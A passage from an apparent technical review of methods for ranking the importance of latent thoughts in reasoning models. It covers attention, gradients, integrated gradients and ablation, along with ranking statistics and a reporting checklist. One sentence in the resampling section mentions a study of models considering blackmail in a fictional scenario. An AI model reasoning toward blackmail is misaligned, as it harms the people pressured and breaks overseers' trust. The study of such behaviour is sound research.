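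The ablations reported alongside the attention results change how the model is trained. Suleymanzade and colleagues varied how many of the six latent thoughts had a target to match, and accuracy rose from 32.7% with no targets to 48.2% with targets for all six. This is good evidence that the targets help the model learn. But each result comes from a different trained model, so the comparison does not show how much a finished model's answer depends on any one thought.

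The thoughts in MUX are also much easier to decode. The five highest-scoring tokens at each thought included 68.6% of the tokens in the matching written step, compared with 12.5% for CODI. But a model may not use the information that can be decoded from its thoughts, and MUX was only slightly more accurate than CODI (56.7% compared with 55.6%).

Replacing one thought at a time with its step-specific mean in both finished models would allow a direct comparison. If MUX's higher lift reflects greater use of the thoughts, its flip rates should also be higher. Blocking attention from the colon to the latent positions would test the same claim for the token where the lifts differed most.

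#### What the theory guarantees

Suleymanzade and colleagues also prove a lower bound on attention to the latent thoughts. Suppose that n thoughts match their targets closely, and that the raw attention score of each exceeds the score of every other token by at least m. With B other tokens in the context, the attention mass A on the latent thoughts satisfies

$$A \ge \frac{n e^m}{n e^m + B}$$

With six thoughts, 69 other tokens and m = 0, the bound is 6/75, or 8%, which is a lift of 1. The average lifts in MUX are well below 1, so the thoughts cannot outscore every other token in every head on every problem. This does not contradict the proof, which shows only that if the training targets would attract more attention than the other tokens, thoughts close enough to those targets will too.

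A second result concerns the hidden-state loss that MUX shares with CODI. If the values at the question and answer-phrase tokens can be mixed to give almost the right hidden state, the model can keep this loss low while putting arbitrarily little attention on the latent thoughts. Suleymanzade and colleagues use this to argue that CODI's loss alone does not guarantee attention to the thoughts.

This is close to Jain and Wallace's argument, and it also weakens the case for using lift as evidence. If attention shares of 1% and 5% can produce nearly the same hidden state, the larger share does not necessarily mean that the thoughts contribute more to the answer.

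### Attention maps and patching in a small CODI model

Liang and Pan checked attention against interventions in their three-layer CODI model. In the basic task, the model combines the first two inputs into an intermediate result, then combines that with the third input to get the answer. In several heads, the answer marker, the token just before the answer, attends strongly to the third input. This suggests the model takes that input directly from the question.

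Patching supports this. When the third input was corrupted, patching the latent positions recovered none of the answers, but patching the answer marker after the second of the three layers recovered all of them. The recovery at the answer marker is weak evidence for a direct route by itself, because that marker comes after everything else and could have received the third input through another token. That token could be the marker that closes latent mode, since a simple classifier could read the third input from it almost perfectly.

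The masking experiment largely rules this out, because accuracy was still 97% when the answer marker could attend to the question and the second latent position but not to the closing marker. So the answer marker must have taken the third input from the question. The attention, patching and masking results all support this route. In longer versions of the task, the answer marker also attended strongly to the last input, and patching the latent positions again recovered nothing when that input was wrong.

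The patching result is also relevant to the MUX comparison. It shows that the third input had reached the answer marker before the last layer, so measuring last-layer attention would have missed the step at which the model read that input. The same could happen in a larger model, although MUX and CODI on Llama have 16 layers and may gather information later.

Attention at the answer is a poor guide to where the intermediate result's influence begins. When Liang and Pan swapped hidden vectors between problems at single positions, the largest effect came from the marker that opens latent mode, just before the first latent thought. Swapping its vectors changed 98.7% of the answers, and 90.1% became the other problem's answer.

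Changing the opening marker has the largest effect on the answer, yet the answer marker gets almost nothing from it directly. When the opening marker was the only one left unblocked among the latent positions and the two markers around them, accuracy was 4.9%, hardly above the 3.8% with all of them blocked. Most likely, the opening marker passes the intermediate result to the first latent thoughts, and the answer marker gets it from them. A ranking based on attention from the answer marker could therefore place the opening marker last.

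## Gradients as a measure of importance

Attention at the answer misses any influence that passes through later thoughts. A gradient includes that influence, and the gradients for all six latent positions can be computed with one normal run and one backward pass. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and most ablations make large ones.

### Three gradient scores

Let A be some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the original answer. Its gradient with respect to latent thought t, $\nabla_{e_t} A$, is a vector with one slope for each dimension of the thought. The gradient norm is the length of that vector:

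$$\text{norm}_t = \left\| \nabla_{e_t} A \right\|$$

It measures how fast the output changes when the thought moves in its most sensitive direction. Gradient times input, which Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies each slope by the matching entry of the thought and adds up the results:

$$\text{GI}_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} A$$

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in the same year. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a chosen baseline to the actual input. With e for all six thoughts together and b for their baselines, it is

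$$\text{IG}_t = (e_t - b_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t} A\big(b + \alpha(e - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points on the path. With enough points, the scores add up to A(e) − A(b), the difference in output between the actual input and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

As in ablation, the result depends on how the researcher treats later thoughts. The gradient estimates the total effect if it flows back through the recurrence, or the direct effect if the researcher blocks it at the later thoughts. Integrated gradients over all six thoughts measures direct effects, because the researcher has to insert each intermediate vector by hand instead of letting the model compute it.

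### The replacement value behind each score

Close to the original thought, the output is approximately linear. For a replacement value r,

$$A(r) \approx A(e_t) + (r - e_t) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} A$$

so the estimated fall in the output from an ablation is

$$A(e_t) - A(r) \approx (e_t - r) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} A$$

With r = 0, the right-hand side is gradient times input, so it estimates the effect of zero ablation. Other replacement values give other scores. The gradient norm corresponds to adding a little random noise. If each entry of the noise has standard deviation σ, the typical change in the output is σ times the norm.

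The table shows these scores for the three-position example, with the attention weights held fixed and no cap on the score. A positive number is an estimated fall in the score, and a negative number is an estimated rise.

| Gradient score | Ablation it estimates | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Small added noise, per unit of σ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | Zero | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
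| Gradient × (input − step-specific mean) | Step-specific mean | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gradient × (input − global mean) | Global mean | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gradient × (input − other problem's value) | Resample | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The score is linear in the values, so every estimate for a replacement value matches the ablation exactly, and the gradient norms equal the attention weights. In a real model the norms and weights would differ, because changing a thought also changes its key and everything that later layers compute from it.

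The rankings disagree even though all five rows use the same three slopes, so two gradient scores can conflict just because they assume different replacement values. Comparing gradient times input with mean ablation has the same problem, because the first assumes a replacement value of zero and the second uses the mean. Researchers checking a gradient score against an ablation should use the same replacement value for both.

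### Saturation

Now suppose the score is capped at 2, as in the redundancy example. The uncapped sum is 2.9, so a small change in any value leaves the score at 2. Every gradient is zero, and so is every gradient times input.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros avoids this because its path starts below the cap. At a fraction α of the way along, the sum is 2.9α, which reaches the cap of 2 when α is about 0.69. The slopes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 up to that point and zero after it, so each position gets about 0.69 of its uncapped contribution.

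| With the score capped at 2 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.41 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Cost of zeroing that position alone | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.38 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 2 |

Integrated gradients gives values close to the Shapley values because both methods divide up the effect of changing all the positions together. A single ablation changes only one position. If the integrated gradients path also changed only the position being scored, the results would match the single ablations exactly, at 0, 0.6 and 0. Disagreement between ordinary integrated gradients and single ablations can therefore be a sign of redundancy rather than an error in either method.

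### Curvature, baselines and the choice of output

Even without a cap, the linear estimate can be wrong when the replacement is large. In the attention example with raw scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, zeroing a thought sets both its value and its raw score to zero, so the attention weights change too.

| Thought set to zero | Actual change in output | Change estimated by gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
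| 1 | +1.70 | +1.44 |
| 2 | −1.15 | −2.19 |
| 3 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

The estimate for the third thought is exact because its raw score was already zero, so ablating it doesn't change the weights. The estimate for the second thought is almost twice the true effect, so gradient times input ranks that thought highest, while ablation ranks the first thought highest.

The leading error in the estimate grows with the square of the distance between the thought and its replacement. In the earlier example, mean ablation moved a thought by 2 and zero ablation moved it by about 10.2. If the curvature were the same in both directions, the error for zero ablation would be about 26 times as large, so gradients should usually estimate the effect of mean ablation better than that of zero ablation.

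The baseline can also change the ranking from integrated gradients. Starting the capped example from the step-specific means of 1, 4 and 1 gives a baseline score of 1.9, and the path reaches the cap after a tenth of the distance. The three positions then get scores of 0, 0.03 and 0.07, so position 3 ranks first instead of position 2, which ranked first with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients divides up the whole score of 2 with the zero baseline, but only the 0.1 by which this problem's score exceeds a typical one with the mean baseline.

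The last choice is which output to differentiate. Suppose there are two possible answers, and z is the model's raw score for its preferred answer minus its raw score for the other. The probability of the preferred answer is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and the slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. At a probability of 99%, that slope is only 0.01. An ablation that lowers z by 6, from 4.6 to −1.4, flips the answer and lowers log p by 1.61, but the linear estimate from the gradient is a drop of only 0.06. Differentiating z avoids this form of saturation, although other parts of the model can still saturate.

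On a single problem with two answers, the factor 1 − p is the same for every position, so it does not change their ranking. In an average over problems, however, it gives much more weight to problems on which the model is unsure.

Uncertainty may also affect a result in *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Their method inserts latent vectors into a middle layer of an ordinary language model and optimises them separately for each problem. For each written token that follows, they measured the norm of its gradient with respect to all the inserted vectors. Connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" had the largest norms on three benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the latents mainly affect how the model links its reasoning steps. But a model is often less certain about a connecting word than about the next digit of a calculation, and that alone would give the connecting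 word a larger gradient. The measure also compares written tokens, so it does not rank the latents.

### Sensitive directions inside latent thoughts

For each latent position, Aswal and colleagues used gradients on actual latent thoughts to find the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the correct answer token with respect to the thought, for many problems.
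2. Stack these gradients into a matrix, one row per problem.
3. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the rows, and keep enough directions to capture 95% of the gradients' energy.
4. Split each thought into its component along those directions and the remainder.
5. Multiply the component by a scale from 0 to 100, add the remainder back, and let the model answer.

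A scale of 0 removes the component, 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and larger scales amplify the component. The control applies the same scaling to an equal number of random directions. The table gives the results for GPT-2.

| Model and task | Accuracy, unchanged | Gradient component removed | Random component removed | Flips at scale 10, gradient / random | Flips at scale 100, gradient / random |
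|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, ProsQA | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 34.4% / 1.2% |
| Coconut with shuffled curriculum, ProsQA | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 43.6% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| CODI, ProsQA | 80.4% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 1.2% / 0.7% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| Pause-as-thought, ProsQA | 95.4% | 95.8% | 95.4% | 2.0% / 0.2% | 49.4% / 1.1% |
| Coconut, GSM8K | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% | 65.7% / 79.9% | 85.7% / 85.4% |
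| Coconut with shuffled curriculum, GSM8K | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% | 69.2% / 93.9% | 92.5% / 99.7% |
| CODI, GSM8K | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 37.5% / 58.2% | 40.0% / 94.4% |
| Pause-as-thought, GSM8K | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 52.5% / 28.2% | 57.4% / 48.1% |

On GSM8K, removing the gradient component from Coconut's thoughts lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the thoughts altogether, which left it at 7.7%. The component spans about 127 of 768 dimensions and makes up roughly 37% of a thought's length. A random component with the same number of dimensions would make up about 41%, but removing one lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that the gradients identify directions that matter for Coconut's arithmetic.

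The shuffled model's results are more surprising, because its accuracy rose to 39.1% when it had no thoughts. Keeping the thoughts but removing their gradient component lowered its accuracy to 9.9%, so damaging thoughts can evidently reduce accuracy more than removing them entirely.

#### Flips at large scales

On ProsQA, removing the component had almost no effect, but amplifying it a hundredfold flipped a third of Coconut's answers and half of pause-as-thought's. Aswal and colleagues interpret this as graded influence and argue that these models do not simply bypass their thoughts.

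The size of the change cannot explain why scaling gradient directions flipped far more answers in Coconut than scaling random ones. On ProsQA, the gradient component is only 2.6% of a thought's length, so scaling it by 100 moves the thought by about 2.6 times its length. A random component with as many dimensions would be about 12% of the length, so the same scaling moves the thought nearly five times as far, by about 12 times its length.

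Unequal sizes help explain why random directions seemed more powerful in the shuffled model on ProsQA. The two kinds of direction had similar effects when they moved the thoughts by similar distances. At a scale of 10, the gradient component moved the thoughts by about 0.4 of their length and flipped 43.6% of the answers. At a scale of 5, random components moved them by nearly 0.6 of their length and flipped 39.7%.

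Many of the amplified thoughts are probably off-distribution. For Coconut on GSM8K, a scale of 100 moves a thought by more than 36 times its own length, and at that scale, moving it along the gradient flips the same share of answers as moving it in a random direction. On ProsQA, a scale of 25 still flipped only 2.4% of Coconut's answers. In the Llama version of pause-as-thought, flips on ProsQA stayed near zero and then jumped at a scale of 100. Aswal and colleagues suggest this jump may come from pushing the model into unnatural states.

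The random control shows that the gradient directions differ from random ones, but the procedure selected them for their effect on the output. The flips show that a large enough push along these directions can change the answer, but not whether the directions have any influence in a normal run. Resample ablation within the gradient component would test this better, because the component would keep a size that the model produces.

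On GSM8K, amplifying the gradient component of CODI's thoughts never flipped more than about 40% of the answers, while amplifying a random component flipped 94%. Normalisation may explain this surprising difference. The model rescales its vectors, so at a large scale a thought is effectively reduced to its amplified component. If the gradient component holds much of what the answer needs, many answers will stay the same, whereas a random component will drown out the useful part.

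#### Correct answer or predicted answer

Aswal and colleagues also repeated the experiment with gradients of the loss on the token the model predicted. Some flip rates changed a lot, although the pattern across models and tasks was similar and they describe the results as nearly identical. For pause-as-thought on ProsQA with GPT-2, a scale of 25 flipped 13.0% of the answers with the original directions and 60.0% with the new ones. For Coconut at a scale of 100, the figures were 34.4% and 48.2%.

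These models answer more than 95% of the questions correctly, so the predicted token should usually be the correct one. The few wrong answers may account for the difference. When a model is confidently wrong, the loss on the correct token has a large gradient and the loss on the predicted token has a small one. A handful of errors could therefore strongly influence the directions computed from the correct token while barely affecting those computed from the predicted token.

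Aswal and colleagues report one flip rate for each model and scale, and use the gradients to compare directions within the thoughts, so none of these results ranks the latent positions.

### Comparisons with removal in text and model components

The most relevant comparisons of gradient scores with ablation are on written reasoning and parts of ordinary language models, so they are only indirect evidence about latent positions.

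Im, Oldfield and colleagues tested integrated gradients on text tokens in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026). They gave two models stories about ethical dilemmas, with or without a hint that the author was in the wrong. They then trained a small network to edit each token's hidden vector midway through the model, so that a run without the hint would produce the next-token probabilities of a run with it, or the reverse. They used integrated gradients to score each token's edit, with 16 points on a path from no edits to all of them. To check the scores, they removed one edit at a time and reran the later layers.

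They checked ten edits in each sequence, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between score and ablation effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ranking edits by length alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added information, though not much for DeepSeek.

The way Im and colleagues chose the edits probably raises these correlations. If the scores and the effects both ranked the five selected edits above the five random ones but agreed on nothing else, the expected rank correlation would still be 0.76. Correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 are therefore compatible with a method that separates important edits from ordinary ones but cannot order the edits within either group. Researchers comparing six latent positions would often need the order within groups too.

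*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to score whole steps of written reasoning, roughly one sentence each. It measures an earlier step's influence on a later one as the norm of the gradient of the later step's summed token probabilities with respect to the earlier step's input embeddings. The procedure first keeps only the shortest opening stretch of the reasoning that is enough for a correct answer. Within that stretch, it uses the scores to discard steps with little influence on the answer, then tries deleting the rest one by one, starting with the least influential. It keeps a deletion if the model still answers correctly at least four times in five and the shortened reasoning remains plausible under the model.

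A better ranking should leave fewer steps. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, the remaining steps made up 27.8% of the opening stretch with the gradient norm, 29.2% with gradient times input, and 26.1% with integrated gradients. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the three methods perform similarly, and use the gradient norm because it takes less computation than integrated gradients.

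However, trying deletions in a random order left 30.0%, so this test barely distinguishes any gradient method from chance. The procedure checks every deletion by making it, which corrects many of the mistakes in a poor ranking, so the three methods could order the steps quite differently and still give nearly equal results. Single deletions would not have distinguished the methods either, because Nikankin and colleagues found that changing one step rarely had a meaningful effect, whichever of four replacements they used. They attribute this to redundancy in the reasoning.

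*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for ranking model components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, on the MIB benchmark. The benchmark scores a ranking by keeping the highest-ranked components and replacing the others with their activations from a matched prompt. The paper's version of gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the difference between the original and matched activations, so it estimates the effect of resample ablation.

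They also introduced a method that learns a ranking by training, and compared the other rankings with it. The weaker gradient methods clearly disagreed with the learned ranking on feed-forward blocks, but not on attention heads. Rankings close to the learned one came from replacing one component at a time and from expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. Averaging gradients over a path may therefore help most where the gradient at a single point is least reliable.

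Completeness doesn't guarantee accuracy. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that complete and linear attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes in its input. Arora and colleagues' method avoids this problem by training directly on the effect of the replacements.

The weakness on feed-forward blocks could matter for latent thoughts. In Coconut on GPT-2, the gradient with respect to the first thought passes back through up to 72 feed-forward blocks at the latent positions, twelve for each of the six, plus those at the answer. For the sixth thought, it passes through only twelve blocks at the latent positions. If the errors of a single-point gradient build up along the way, gradient times input would be least reliable for the earliest positions.

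## Comparing rankings and reading a disagreement

Suppose gradients rank latent position 2 first and ablation ranks position 4 first. The two methods may respond to different things in the model, or the order may depend on which problems happened to be in the test set. A correlation between the rankings rarely shows which explanation is right, because it compares only six positions.

### What a correlation over six positions can show

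The usual measure of agreement is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With d for the difference between a position's two ranks and n for the number of positions, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For six positions without ties, this is 1 − Σd²/35.

Six positions have 720 possible orderings. Only 12 of them correlate with a given ranking at 0.886 or more, the threshold for two-sided significance at the 5% level. Swapping the first and third places in a ranking gives a correlation of 0.77 with the original, which is not significant. Two unrelated orderings reach 0.5 or more about 15% of the time.

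A correlation below 0.886 does not show that two methods disagree, because the test only checks whether they agree more than random orderings would. Judging disagreement requires knowing how stable each ranking is. If each method gives the same ranking on new sets of problems, a correlation of 0.6 between them is a real disagreement, even though it is not significantly different from zero.

The stability of an ablation ranking depends partly on the number of problems. Suppose all six positions had a true flip rate of 15% on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, where the 95% margin is about two percentage points. If flips at different positions were independent, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 2.5 points on average, and the ranking would reflect only noise. Li and colleagues draw error bars on their flip rates, but the caption calls them only "estimation uncertainty",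 so it is unclear whether they cover the choice of problems, the training run or both.

Flip rates at different positions are measured on the same problems, so the margin of error on the difference between two rates depends on how many of the same answers flip in both cases. Suppose overwriting position 3 flips 198 answers and overwriting position 4 flips 172, a difference of two percentage points. If 120 answers flip in both cases, the margin of error is 1.7 points, and the difference is probably real. If only 20 do, the margin is 2.7 points, and the difference may be due to chance. A chart of six flip rates with separate error bars does not show this overlap.

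### Average rankings and single problems

An average ranking can differ from the ranking on every problem. In this example, each number is how much the score falls when one position is ablated.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Problem B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Average effect | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Average rank | 2 | 2 | 2 | tied |

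Position 2 has the largest average effect, but it is not the most important position on either problem. Ranking the positions on each problem and then averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie.

Researchers in other areas have faced the same choice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), a study of image models, ranks the regions of each image before averaging, so that unusual raw scores have less influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods that trace a model's output back to its training examples. It measures agreement between two methods separately for each test case, then averages the results. Measuring agreement case by case suits an auditor who wants to know which latent thought mattered for a particular answer.

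Comparing methods problem by problem requires a continuous measure, such as the change in the answer's log-probability, because checking whether the answer flips gives only a yes or no for each position. A continuous measure also gives much more statistical power. The correlation between two random orderings of six positions has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so its average over 1,319 problems has a standard error of about 0.012.

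A positive average could arise only because both methods give the same position the highest score on most problems. To check, a researcher can pair one method's scores on each problem with the other method's scores on a different problem. Any agreement that remains comes from how both methods score the positions on average, not from anything specific to a problem.

An average ablation effect can hide large variation. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines language-model features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden vectors into simpler parts. Differences between the places where a feature was most active accounted for 67.4% of the variance in its ablation effect. Yet the correlation between effect and position in the text was only −0.087, so a plot of average effect against position would have looked almost flat.

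### Comparing a disagreement with each method's own noise

Split-half noise is the difference between two rankings that the same method produces from different halves of the data. To measure it, the researcher randomly splits the problems in half, ranks the positions on each half, and repeats this many times. If the rankings from two methods differ no more than each method's own split-half rankings do, the data give no evidence of a conflict between the methods.

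*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) applied this test to attention heads. Pruning shrinks a model by deleting its least important parts, so it depends on a reliable ranking. Mishra measured a head's raw importance by how much mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on its written reasoning. Mishra then subtracted the head's importance on matched text without reasoning to get a second score, "reasoning-specific" importance.

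The apparent difference between the two rankings was about the size of the split-half noise. When Mishra compared the top 5%, 10% and 20% of heads, the divergence was 1.00, 1.08 and 0.97 times that noise. Mishra concludes that reasoning-specific importance cannot be separated from general importance.

A ratio near 1 can mean that the rankings are the same or that the data are too noisy to distinguish them. The second possibility is a serious one here, because subtracting one noisy score from another adds their noise together. Charles Spearman, who introduced the rank correlation, also worked out in 1904 how measurement error lowers a correlation. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reliabilities of two methods, meaning the correlation of each with a repeat of itself, the highest correlation to expect between them is roughly

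$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

If two rankings have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the ceiling on their correlation is 0.6, so an observed correlation of 0.55 would be close to the maximum. A split-half correlation slightly understates the reliability of the full ranking because it compares rankings that are each based on only half the problems.

Some effects are too small to rank reliably. When Mishra ablated single feed-forward units in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 units. The order of latent positions with flip rates near zero may also be unreliable.

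With only six positions, even a split-half correlation is coarse. For a more direct check, the researcher can draw 1,319 problems at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recompute both rankings, and repeat this a thousand times, counting how often the two methods order positions 2 and 4 differently. If they do so in nearly every draw, sampling error does not explain the disagreement.

#### Stable rankings that measure different things

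A conflict between rankings can be far larger than the noise and still come entirely from an error in the ablation code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on a task that required copying a word. A head's output should be zeroed before the layer mixes it with the outputs of the other heads. An existing program that Huang checked zeroed after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's output instead.

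The correct ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between two separate sets of 100 examples. Its correlation with the faulty program's ranking was 0.110, and the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. This gap came from where the faulty program applied the zeros, and noise in the correct ranking cannot explain it. Overwriting a latent thought's cached keys and values instead of the thought itself could change a ranking of latent positions in the same way.

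In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a sequence of checks before reporting that two methods disagree. They first check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units. They then check that both represent a missing input in the same way and use the same baseline, and finally that each method's approximation error is small when measured against a more exact calculation. They cite a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that much of this kind of disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities.

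A fair comparison of rankings of latent positions requires every method to use the same output, replacement value and treatment of later thoughts. Attention has no replacement value to match, so its ranking can differ from an ablation ranking even when both measurements are correct.

### Three measures of importance in written reasoning

The fullest comparison of importance measures on reasoning steps concerns written reasoning. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the steps are sentences from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. The comparison used three measures:

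- Resampling. The model continues its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. The researchers keep the second kind of continuation only if the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then compare the final answers, or check how often a particular later sentence still appears.
- Receiver attention. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it gets through these heads from later sentences, leaving out its nearest neighbours.
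- Blocking. They stop all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how the next-token probabilities change in each later sentence.

The table gives the average Spearman correlations. All of them concern a sentence's effect on later sentences, not on the final answer.

| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
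| Receiver attention and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, given that the resampling scores are noisy and that resampling measures a total effect while blocking is meant to isolate a direct one. The higher correlation for nearby sentences fits this difference between total and direct effects, since less of the influence between nearby sentences can pass through other sentences.

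The three measures are clearly related, but correlations near 0.2 are too low to use one in place of another. Much of the disagreement could be noise. Ranking the sentences twice, from separate sets of 50 continuations, would show how much.

Even two measures based on the model's answers disagreed. When the researchers made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. Under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt had larger effects than calculations. A plan can determine which calculations follow, but that effect will not appear in an answer the model gives before doing them. Truncating latent thoughts can likewise miss an early thought that matters only through later ones.

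#### Removing the receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether the receiver heads matter. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Removing the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, lowered accuracy to 27.7%. Removing 512 heads that were mostly other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3%. With 256 heads removed, accuracy was 48.8% for the receiver heads and 52.7% for the comparison heads, with widely overlapping intervals. The result for 512 heads suggests that receiver heads are more important than others, but it doesn't establish that the sentences they attend to are important.

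An informal follow-up posted to a forum came closer to testing that link. The experimenter removed 20 receiver heads and recalculated the resampling scores. If these heads carry the influence of planning sentences, removing them should make those sentences less important. Instead, planning sentences became more important and calculations less so. The experiment covered one problem with 12 continuations, far too little data to draw a conclusion.

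### What carries over to latent thoughts

Blocking can be applied directly to latent positions, as masking, but receiver attention needs some changes. Bogdan and colleagues identify receiver heads by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far above the rest. If a head puts all its attention on one of 144 sentences, the kurtosis is about 142. With six latent positions it can never exceed 4.2, so a head's largest weight would be a more useful measure. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that a sentence's place in the text affects its score, and the same may be true of latent positions.

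Resampling does not carry over to latent reasoning, because a latent thought has no built-in alternatives. In written reasoning, a researcher can use the model's own token probabilities to draw a different sentence that the model might well have written. You, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* that latent models produce a single vector, with no probability distribution to sample from. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) notes that in Coconut, sampling can vary the written answer but not the latent thoughts before it.

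Researchers can add randomness themselves, either by adding noise to the thoughts or by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but they then have to choose how much. You et al. recommend noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 in each dimension for Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, and 0.01 to 0.03 for other latent reasoning models on Llama. *GTS* (2026) introduces a trained sampler that adjusts the noise to the context, but the alternatives then come from the sampler rather than the reasoning model. The filter for different meanings would also be hard to apply, since nobody can read a latent thought and judge whether it means the same as the original.

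The loss matters because models respond differently to text they would not have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail in a fictional scenario. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other contexts had no effect on the nearby reasoning in about 25% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for sentences the model generated at that point. A latent thought from another problem is also out of context, so resample ablation might understate a position's importance. It could also overstate that importance, because a Coconut model has at most five more thoughts in which to recover, while a model that reasons in writing can correct itself at length.

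Macar and colleagues also found that a model often restates an idea after they remove it, so they resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out before measuring the effect. In a latent reasoning model, later thoughts can similarly recompute what an overwrite removed. If a researcher can decode an intermediate result, checking whether it reappears at later positions would distinguish an unnecessary thought from one the model could replace.

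### From a pattern to its cause

The table applies once the methods use matching definitions and the disagreement is larger than the noise.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| High attention, small effect | Attention sink; values that cancel; other positions with the same information | Multiply the weights by the size of the values, which is usually small for a sink. Then ablate the position together with each of the others. |
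| Low attention, large effect | Influence through later thoughts; one head that reads the position; damage from the replacement itself | Hold later thoughts at their original values. Inspect and mask heads separately. Repeat with the step-specific mean. |
| Zero gradient, large effect | Saturated output; a response that is flat nearby but changes further away | Differentiate the gap between the raw scores of the top two answers. Then move the thought towards the replacement in small steps. |
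| Large zero effect, small mean effect | Reliance on the position's average; disruption from the zeros | Try norm-matched noise and the mean from another position. |
| Small single effect, large joint effect | Shared information; self-repair; lack of practice without latent thoughts | Ablate pairs. Measure what other routes contribute before and after. Compare with a model trained to answer directly as well. |

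A disagreement can have several causes, so one test may explain only part of it. The tests are also more conclusive when a replacement does no harm. In the fourth row, for example, if noise leaves the answers unchanged, the model does not need the position's average, and the zeros must have caused the damage. If noise is harmful too, the model may need the average, or the noise itself may be disruptive.

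### A minimal reporting standard

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score the importance of input features. Their checklist excludes research on a model's internal workings, so a standard for latent positions needs some different items. The items below would be enough for a reader to interpret a ranking and compare it with another.

1. The exact intervention: how the study numbers the positions, which vector and layers it overwrites, and whether later thoughts are recomputed. Huang's two rankings had no top heads in common because of one such detail.
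2. Results for at least two replacement values, zero and the step-specific mean, because zeros alone can exaggerate how much the model needs its thoughts.
3. Flips in each direction, plus a continuous measure. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and near 100% it can miss a loss of confidence. Huang's model scored 0.0% on arithmetic and 99.5% on copying, but log-probability could still register changes on both.
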